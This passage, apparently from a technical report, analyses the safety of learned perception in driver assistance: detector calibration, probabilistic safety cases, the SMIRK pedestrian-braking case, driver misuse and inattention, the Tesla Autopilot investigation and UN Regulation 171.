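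The analysis next moves back to the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. The tracker keeps an object in memory for a few frames after the detector loses it, so short gaps never reach the planner. Engineers can analyze the logic of the planner and tracker exactly because both are conventional software. They cannot do this for the neural network, so the analysis stops there and yields a limit on how often the network may produce the hazardous pattern.

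Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method with a real driving program in a detailed simulator. They deleted the detections of a stationary vehicle from consecutive frames, at the moment when this would do the most harm, and repeated each test 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missing frames, crashed in 17 percent of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. Their model had predicted that up to 16 missing frames were safe, so its estimate was conservative. The absence of collisions in 100 runs at 23 frames is still consistent with a true crash rate of up to 3 percent.

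MoSAFE needs a point in the software where engineers can read what the detector has reported. It therefore does not work for systems made mainly of neural networks that pass each other internal numbers instead of lists of objects. New driving software increasingly takes this form.

### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A planner can allow for errors if it knows how much to trust each detection. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 really exist. To check this, a tester sorts the detections into groups with similar scores and calculates the expected calibration error:

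ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b of the N detections, accuracy_b is the share of the group's detections that are correct, and confidence_b is their average score. If a group of 1,000 detections has an average score of 0.9 and 700 are correct, the error for that group is 0.2. Developers can often reduce the error by rescaling the scores after training, without changing which objects the detector finds.

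A detector that is well calibrated on average can still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose that 80 percent of the detections with a score of 0.9 come from daytime, where 95 percent are correct, and the rest come from night, where 70 percent are correct. Overall, 90 percent are correct, so the detector appears perfectly calibrated at that score even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at night. Calibration also covers only the objects a detector reports, so it does not measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

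Differences in calibration also complicate comparisons. Kaul and colleagues used a score threshold of 0.1 for every program, which let through more doubtful detections from some than from others.

Uncertainty can come from noise or from a lack of knowledge. A distant pedestrian may return only three lidar points, too few to distinguish a person from a post. More training data of the same kind will not add points, so the remedy is a better sensor or a lower speed. More data can help when an object is clearly visible but unlike anything in the training data, as an overturned lorry may be.

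One way to separate the two is to train several networks and compare their answers. If each network estimates an object's distance as an average μ with a variance σ², the total variance is

average of σ² + variance of μ

The first term represents noise and the second a lack of knowledge. If five networks all estimate 20 m, give or take 2 m, the uncertainty is mostly noise. If they estimate 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 m, each give or take 0.5 m, they disagree because the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement does not prove that the networks are right, because networks trained on the same images can all be confidently wrong about the same lorry. Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors in such networks.

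### From a crash rate to a detector requirement

An acceptance criterion limits harm per kilometre, while a detector test gives errors per frame. Salay and colleagues tried to connect the two with a structured argument that they call the Integration Safety Case for Perception. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) ≤ P(scenario) · P(error pattern | scenario) · P(crash | error pattern, scenario)

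They then add up the hazards and include an allowance for any they have overlooked. Their worked example has one hazard, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h fails to brake for a stopped car because its lidar detector, PointPillars, misses it.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often the scenario occurs | One stopped car every 500 m |
| Find the shortest dangerous interruption of braking | 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames |
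| Add the frames that the tracker bridges | 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames |
| Count the frames in the longest approach | 55 |
| Measure the miss rate per frame in ordinary scenes | 5.2%, at most 6.7% with 99% confidence |
| Measure it in crowded scenes | 4.5%, at most 11.0% with 99% confidence |
| Calculate the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes, 1 in 485 in crowded ones |
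| Combine the two by how often crowded scenes occur | 1 in 10,000 approaches |

If every such pattern ended in a crash, there would be one crash per 5,000 km at two approaches per kilometre. This is an upper limit, because 14 scattered misses may do no harm.

The argument can also run in the other direction, from the criterion to the detector. Suppose the team accepts one crash of this kind per million km. With two approaches per kilometre, the error pattern may occur in at most one approach in two million. The calculation uses the binomial distribution:

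Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(55−k) ≤ 1 / 2,000,000, with k running from 14 to 55

C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 55 frames, and p is the miss rate per frame. The largest p that satisfies the condition is about 5.1 percent. An ordinary research detector therefore comes close to meeting a demanding safety target, and an engineer should be suspicious of that result.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the frames are independent. If they are fully dependent, the detector must miss no more than one stopped car in two million, a requirement about 100,000 times as strict. Even a few persistent misses can invalidate the argument. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. The average miss rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the car using the detector crashes once every 500 km. Salay and colleagues acknowledge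 that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, and propose separate calculations for the two groups. A team using this method would then need to know which cars are unusual for its detector.

The data are a further weakness. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of the calculated risk, yet the test set contained only 67 such frames, and the detector missed the car in three of them. Salay and colleagues calculated the upper limit on the miss rate with an approximation that is unreliable for so few misses. An exact calculation gives about 15 percent instead of 11, which makes the chance of the error pattern in crowded scenes about 18 times as high. All the frames came from clear summer days in and around one German city, so the result does not extend to rain or darkness.

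Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid assuming independence by measuring the pattern of misses directly. For the car in their simulator, a tester would count how often the detector misses a stationary vehicle in at least 24 of 56 consecutive frames, with separate counts for different vehicles, roads and weather. They argue that a team can estimate the risk this way without identifying the condition that triggers each miss, although Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for triggering conditions. This is reasonable for estimating a rate, but engineers still have to find the cause of the misses to repair the detector.

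Measuring the pattern directly requires recordings of whole approaches instead of single frames. To show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in at most one approach in two million, the team needs about six million approaches without an occurrence. At two approaches per kilometre, that is 3.0 million km of driving, the same distance that a direct road test of the crash rate would require. The original calculation required less driving only because it assumed independence.

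## A worked safety case: pedestrian braking with a learned detector

Test results can support a decision to release a system only when they are part of an argument, which engineers call a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a test, analysis or review can support each one. They also state their assumptions, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step to dispute.

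In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a learned component in driver assistance. Anyone can obtain the program, the test reports and 185 GB of images.

### The system and its domain

SMIRK is a Level 1 system that can brake but not steer. Its operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

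The SMIRK braking system uses radar to detect objects and measure their speed. If the car would reach an object in less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor compares the detection with the training data, and rules reject physically implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

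The monitor, a second network, blocks braking when it cannot rebuild an image accurately enough. The team first gave it the whole camera image. It then detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog well, but a simple shape on the road barely affected how accurately it rebuilt the image. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it can cancel braking but cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed.

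### From hazards to numerical limits

The team followed the SOTIF process, which was still in draft, and identified two hazards in a workshop. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, and either could be fatal. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as almost uncontrollable.

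ISO 21448 leaves developers to decide how to turn such hazards into requirements for a neural network. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* observes that the standard treats a learned model as a black box. AMLAS adds detail in six stages, each ending with a template for part of the safety argument. The process produces 34 items, including requirements, datasets, logs and test results. The two methods fit together roughly as follows.

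| SOTIF activity | What the SMIRK team did | What AMLAS adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function (Clause 5) | Described the system and its domain | Stage 1: define the learned component's role in safety |
| Identify hazards (Clause 6) | Held the hazard workshop | Stage 2: write measurable requirements for the model |
| Analyse causes (Clause 7) | Recorded weaknesses, such as partly visible pedestrians | Stage 6: document expected errors and the system's response |
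| Modify the function (Clause 8) | Switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m, where it was unreliable | Stages 3 and 4: justify the data and training decisions |
| Test known scenarios (Clause 10) | Tested the model on images and the whole system in 38 scenarios | Stages 5 and 6: verify with unused data, then test the integrated system |
| Look for unknown scenarios (Clause 11) | Repeated the 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent | No separate stage |

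The search for unknown scenarios is the weakest match, because small changes to a known scenario are unlikely to reveal a new kind of hazard.

AMLAS is most specific about data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For SMIRK, complete data had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m. The team judged balance by comparing its simulated people with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men account for 57 percent of pedestrian deaths in Sweden but 50 percent of the SMIRK data, because the team increased the share of women to reduce possible gender bias.

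The numerical limits rest largely on judgement and earlier work. The 93 percent accuracy requirement comes from an example that Hawkins and colleagues gave only as an illustration. Borg and colleagues checked in the simulator that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of harm. In AMLAS, the wider safety analysis is meant to supply such a rate. Without one, the safety case can show that the detector meets its limits, but not that meeting them makes the risk acceptable.

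### Training and verification

Scripts generated 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The developers trained the detector on images of two men and a woman, with some images of cylinders as examples of other objects. For the final verification, they set aside a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, along with cubes and pyramids. Engineers from a different company led this verification and had no part in developing the model.

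The verification data contain 208,884 images but have limited variety because they show only three people. The table gives the results for the main requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
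| Groups of five successive images with at least two misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 percent. SMIRK also met its requirements for position and processing speed. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

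Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1 percent of the groups, while the tests use a limit of 3 percent, with no explanation for the difference. The detector alone meets both limits on repeated misses, but it needs the monitor to meet the limit on false positives, and with the monitor it meets only the 3 percent limit on repeated misses.

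### The missed road worker

The monitor reduced false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 m, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker. The published results list him under "males", but he is the only man in the verification data.

The same scripts generated the images of all three people, so the road worker should appear in about a third of the images at close range. On that assumption, SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 percent of his images within 50 m, above the 7 percent limit. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK meets the main requirements for them. Within 80 m, however, the system with the monitor missed the child in only 294 images.

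SMIRK is also designed to keep rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection could therefore prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

The monitor could still make SMIRK safer overall. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids, and the monitor rejected all of them. Most of the others were poorly fitted boxes around a distant child, for whom braking would have been correct. The detector mistook a pyramid for a pedestrian in almost 3 percent of the images that showed a shape, and most objects on a real road are not pedestrians. Whether avoiding needless braking is worth the extra misses depends on how often a car meets each kind of object, which cannot be determined from the simulated data.

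SMIRK also performed poorly on pedestrians at the edge of the image, who might be only partly visible. With the monitor, it missed the pedestrian in 22 percent of 1,031 such images.

Whole-system tests did not reveal the problem with the road worker. The team selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the road worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. One car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact, but the other was still travelling at almost its original speed of 58 km/h when it hit a pedestrian running towards it.

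SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios or in their 13 randomised repeats. If we treat these as 26 independent trials, the result is still consistent with needless braking in up to 11 percent of such encounters.

### What would have to change for a real car

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most.

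The simulated road contains only what the scripts put there, so the detector has seen very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. All the simulated people have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests. The simulator also labels every image automatically, whereas people would have to label real recordings and would make mistakes.

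A useful domain would include other traffic, darkness and several pedestrians at once. The requirements also cover only upright people, so SMIRK does not have to detect someone lying on the road. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected depends on the scene containing only one object. SMIRK responds to an unfamiliar object by leaving the braking to the driver, which would not be possible at Level 4.

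Liability was a concern even in this simulated project. The industrial partners were highly reluctant to be linked by name to anything that might imply responsibility for the system. The team therefore removed most of the information about which partner had done what, and accepts that this weakens the study. Outsiders will find it harder to check the claim that the testing was independent.

### When ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level

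The SMIRK team treated its detector as relevant to safety from the start. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that developers may not treat a component this way if their ISO 26262 analysis assigns it no integrity level. In their one worked case, the hands-off assistant wrongly locates the car on a motorway when it is on an ordinary road nearby. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle or an object.

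The analysis traces the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software and derives nine requirements. For example, the software must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

The case is convincing as an example, but it does not establish the size of the risk, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. They describe the requirements as a proof of concept and report no tests of them.

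The paper also does not derive its limits. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The paper gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptable rate. To meet that rate, no more than one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event, and a safety case would need evidence for that ratio. SMIRK has a similar gap between its limits and the risk, but its team did train a detector and measure its errors.

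### Safety cases for deployed systems

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published its method for building a safety case but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which uses the terms "acceptance criterion" and "validation target" from ISO 21448. The method also adapts the standard's causal model, which runs from triggering condition to harm, and adds faults and cyberattacks to it.

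For each of Waymo's test methods, the case must show that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the system meets it. In collision avoidance tests, for example, the system must perform at least as well as a model of an attentive driver in conflicts that another road user starts. The standard table includes columns for limitations and for why Waymo rejected alternatives, in response to Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage people to look only for favourable evidence. However, the evidence column contains links to internal documents. Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper".

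In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors examined the company's policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed industry guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. The audit is evidence that Waymo builds and maintains its case in an orderly way, but the announcement includes no thresholds or test results. Aurora, another American developer, published a safety case framework in 2023, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) lists among its references.

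SMIRK carries no passengers, but its safety case is much more open than Waymo's. Outsiders can compare SMIRK's requirements with its results, which they cannot do for Waymo, and see that the tests used a different limit from the one required and that the monitor often rejected the road worker.

SMIRK shows that a team can carry out SOTIF and AMLAS together, from the first hazard workshop to the final tests. This took a two-year project, even for one pedestrian on an empty road. The results do not show that the same detector would be safe on another road, or even in another simulator. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues ran very similar braking tests in two simulators and found that the results could differ considerably.

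## Studies of drivers: misuse and inattention

The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Every Level 2 system depends on a similar assumption, which holds only while the driver watches the road. The risk from a perception failure therefore depends partly on what drivers do when the car steers for them.

### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as usage that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The term does not imply blame and includes unintentional acts, such as nodding off. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system.

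The analysis team first treats direct misuse, such as using a highway function in a city, as a potential triggering condition. It becomes a triggering condition once the team establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. Misuse may be only part of the condition. In ISO's example, a problem arises only when the car reaches a stop sign that it does not detect.

Indirect misuse is never a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 assistant steers does not cause the assistant to misread the road, but can no longer correct it if it does. The team therefore analyses the sleep as a loss of controllability.

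A location check can stop drivers from using a highway function on city streets, but handling a sleeping driver requires a system that detects sleep and responds. ISO counts both behaviours as misuse whether or not the car has such a safeguard.

### Two triggers in one scenario

ISO works through an example of a Level 2 highway assistant with a driver-monitoring camera. Harm requires three things to coincide:

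- a triggering condition makes the sensing fail, so the car follows a wrong path;
- the driver is inattentive and does not notice in time;
- another triggering condition makes the monitoring camera miss the inattention.

The example has two functional insufficiencies, one in the sensing and one in the monitoring. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant steers wrongly once every 10,000 km, the driver is inattentive 10 percent of the time, and the camera misses 20 percent of that inattention. If these are independent, a steering error occurs while the driver is inattentive and unwarned once every 500,000 km.

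The two cameras' failures may not be independent, because low sun can affect both. It can hide lane markings from the front camera, and it makes drivers put on sunglasses, which can hide their eyes from the cabin camera. If the steering errors happen mainly in low sun, and the cabin camera then misses 60 percent of inattention, a steering error coincides with undetected inattention once every 167,000 km. A team that tested the two cameras separately could overlook this shared cause.

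The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for Level 2 systems, warns that the better a system drives, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. In the example, if engineers halve the steering errors but drivers become inattentive 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the rate of steering errors that happen while the driver is inattentive stays the same.

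### The boundary with abuse

The standard excludes deliberate abuse, presumably because no developer can design against every determined person. But it does cover some deliberate acts. For example, it classes using a highway function in a city as misuse, even though drivers who do this often do so on purpose.

The standard's definition of misuse is also inconsistent with the standard's scope. The definition excludes only deliberate alterations and intent to harm, while the scope excludes every deliberate and clear violation of the intended use. A driver who watches a film on a phone while using Level 2 automation alters nothing and intends no harm, so this is misuse under the definition, and the developer has to address it. A developer who relied on the scope could call it abuse and ignore it.

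Tricks that defeat driver monitoring are even harder to classify. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, reports that a weight on the steering wheel is enough to defeat the monitoring in some cars. Regulation 171 requires systems to aim to prevent foreseeable risks from "misuse or abuse", so applying it does not require classifying these tricks as one or the other.

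Add-on devices raise a related problem. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Comma AI's openpilot devices after five crashes that killed three people (Castillo, 2026, *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*). To the carmaker, an owner who fits such a device has altered the car, but to Comma AI that owner is an ordinary user whose attention may wander. ISO 21448 applies to systems installed in series-production vehicles, and it is unclear whether that includes a device the owner adds later.

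### How attention changes with use

Mütze summarises two naturalistic studies from 2021, which recorded people on their ordinary journeys. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers who had used assisted driving before were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they used such systems. The odds of drivers having both hands off the wheel or handling a phone rose significantly compared with manual driving.

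Drivers choose when to switch assistance on, which may weaken the comparison by Dunn and colleagues. If drivers prefer to use it on quiet stretches of highway, where they might check a phone anyway, the road explains part of the difference. The change over time that Reagan and colleagues observed is harder to explain this way. It also matters more for a safety case, because a developer who measures attention in the first week may overestimate how well drivers will supervise the system after several months.

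Mütze also cites a 2006 naturalistic study by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers did their own steering, so the figure may not apply to Level 2 cars. A Level 2 car keeps its lane and distance during most such glances, and the danger is concentrated in the few moments when the system errs.

Steering design can also influence attention. Some systems stay on when the driver steers a little. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of cars with these systems are more inclined to take an active role. IIHS also reports that in two of its other studies, drivers failed to pay attention despite monitoring and reminders.

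### Ratings for driver monitoring

In March 2024, IIHS (2024) published its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. For a good rating, a system has to monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and give visual and audible warnings when the driver stops paying attention to the road. The ratings also cover emergency procedures, lane changes and whether the system works with seat belts unfastened.

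IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of the 14 systems met all the monitoring requirements. Ford's two systems came closest. They gave an alert immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera or face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera. Both could detect when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

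Eleven systems received the lowest overall rating, "poor". Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn't Making Drivers Safer, Report Says* lists General Motors' Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems as "marginal", the next grade up. 2023 software versions of Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) were rated poor in five of the seven categories.

These tests identify gaps in the equipment. They do not measure how attentive drivers are, and a driver using a system with a good rating could still be looking at the road while thinking about something else. Software updates also quickly make the results outdated.

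### The Autopilot investigation

The largest body of evidence on inattention at Level 2 comes from crashes. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after Teslas crashed at scenes where first responders were working, and expanded the investigation in June 2022.

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It analyzed 446 of them in detail, using video, data recorders and logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

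| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
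| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more.

Few drivers used that time to brake or steer. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The figure for steering was 78 percent. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid the fatal crash.

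The drivers had still met the requirements of Tesla's monitoring. The car did not respond adequately to a hazard, the driver was not watching, and the monitoring did not correct the driver's inattention. This closely matches ISO's two-trigger example.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that had few restrictions on its use. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance and then resumed it, so drivers could correct the car without switching the assistance off.

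The crash data show that many drivers failed to respond to hazards they could have seen, but not how often this happens per kilometre. The data exclude cases in which an attentive driver braked in time, and people driving manually also hit things in plain view. NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, partly because Tesla mostly received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deployed in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police in 2021.

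### Misleading names and mode confusion

NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". The agency wrote that the name may lead drivers to trust the automation too much, which is a plausible judgement but not a measured effect. Researchers cannot use crash records to separate the effect of the name from that of experience with the system, because everyone who drove with Autopilot also saw how well it usually steered. To measure the name's effect, an experiment would have to describe the same system to different groups under different names.

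The evidence is stronger for mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about whether a function is on. ISO notes that this can lead directly to a hazard. In the 111 crashes involving Autosteer, drivers appear to have turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automated steering without realising they had done so, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. In the detailed analysis, 43 of 55 such crashes happened less than five seconds after the override.

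Drivers can also believe a system is on when they never engaged it. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used FSD for years, wrongly assumed it was engaged, bent down to pick up his phone, and crashed into oncoming traffic. Monitoring that works only while the assistance is active would not have warned him.

### The recall and what followed

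Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. In its filing, the company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. According to Teslarati, the update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

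NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

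By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion on the remedy.

Concern about inattention has since extended to FSD, also a Level 2 system. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how the safeguards perform when something blocks the cabin camera or drivers use hats and sunglasses to interfere with the camera. By then NHTSA had opened two other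 investigations of FSD that were still under way, one into traffic violations and one into poor visibility.

If genuine, the videos show that the monitoring can fail to keep a driver awake, but not how often. Fatal crash reports have a similar limitation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings that list one of the systems as engaged. Redactions limit what the public can learn from such records, and engagement alone does not establish that the system or an inattentive driver caused the crash.

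### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 entered into force on 22 September 2024. It applies to type approval in Europe and other participating countries, but not in the United States. A Level 2 system may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor the driver for disengagement. The car must check both the driver's hands and eyes, and looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road.

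Above 10 km/h, UNECE sets the following latest times for each response, counted from the moment the driver disengages.

| Driver's behaviour | First warning | Stronger warning | Car begins its emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 18 s |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Hands off, but eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |

After 13 seconds at the latest, a driver who keeps looking away also receives an instruction to take control. The emergency response brings the car to a stop. If this response starts more than once, the system must stay unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

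These rules are much stricter than the earlier ones in Regulation 79. According to Mütze, systems under the earlier rules checked only the driver's hands, and a car could travel for a minute without anyone holding the wheel before the system switched off. But Mütze objects to the new five-second limit for eyes and would prefer two seconds, or at most the 3.5 seconds that EU rules for distraction warnings generally allow above 50 km/h.

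The Autopilot data support the objection. The hazard was visible for less than five seconds in 50 of the 109 crashes for which this time was measured. A driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared could have hit it before Regulation 171 required any warning to look back at the road. But a shorter limit would produce more unnecessary alerts, and drivers may learn to ignore or defeat alerts that annoy them.

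Whatever the timing rules, cameras also cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving. According to the regulation, monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement. The regulation allows a car to treat the driver as attentive again after a 200-millisecond glance, although manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away.

UN negotiators have widened what driver-assistance systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a new series of amendments. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the car initiates away from highways, periods when it does not ask the driver to hold the wheel, and better monitoring. Norway warned that this could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier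 versions were safe enough. The chair of the responsible task force did not address that request, replying that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

Outsiders cannot easily check how individual systems perform. Europe approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep confidential, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

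### Misuse by the driver or insufficiency of the design?

Tesla says that Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. On this view, a driver who knowingly ignores this rule is responsible for the result. Regulation 171 also leaves responsibility with the driver. A practical argument for this is that drivers who expect the manufacturer to take the blame may supervise even less.

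The opposing argument is that a design should not depend on behaviour that people predictably fail to keep up. NHTSA found the same pattern of crashes across all Tesla models and hardware versions, which is hard to attribute to a few careless drivers. The agency's comparison with other manufacturers suggests that Tesla had practical alternatives.

Under ISO 21448, the same case can involve both indirect misuse, when the driver falls asleep, and a functional insufficiency, when the system cannot prevent this or detect and mitigate it. A developer therefore cannot exclude the sleeping driver from the analysis by citing the manual. This is sound engineering, because the team has to reduce the risk whoever a court would hold liable. The standard does not specify how reliable the monitoring must be, so the team has to derive that from its acceptance criterion and defend it.

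Driver inattention also affects the calculation of acceptable failure rates. A team that assumes drivers are attentive will enter a low probability that people cannot control a hazardous event, and so allow more perception errors. If attention declines over months of use, that probability rises and the allowed error rate becomes too high, even though the software has not changed.

### Limits of simulator and volunteer studies

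To measure that probability, researchers need to know how drivers respond when a system fails. In a simulator, they can safely stage the same failure for every participant and time each response precisely. But participants know that a crash cannot hurt them, and many will expect something to happen during the session. An hour in a simulator also cannot reproduce the trust that builds over months of uneventful driving.

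Volunteers driving real cars can provide months of data. But they know that cameras are recording them, and people who agree to this may be more careful than average. Owners who chose an assistance system may also differ from people who find one in a rental car. Researchers cannot stage dangerous failures in ordinary traffic, so they usually measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands, rather than how they take over in an emergency.

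Sample size limits both methods. If all 40 participants in a simulator take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, a team would have to test about 3,000 drivers without a single failure, and repeat the tests if an update changed the warnings.

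## Crash investigations and recalls of deployed systems

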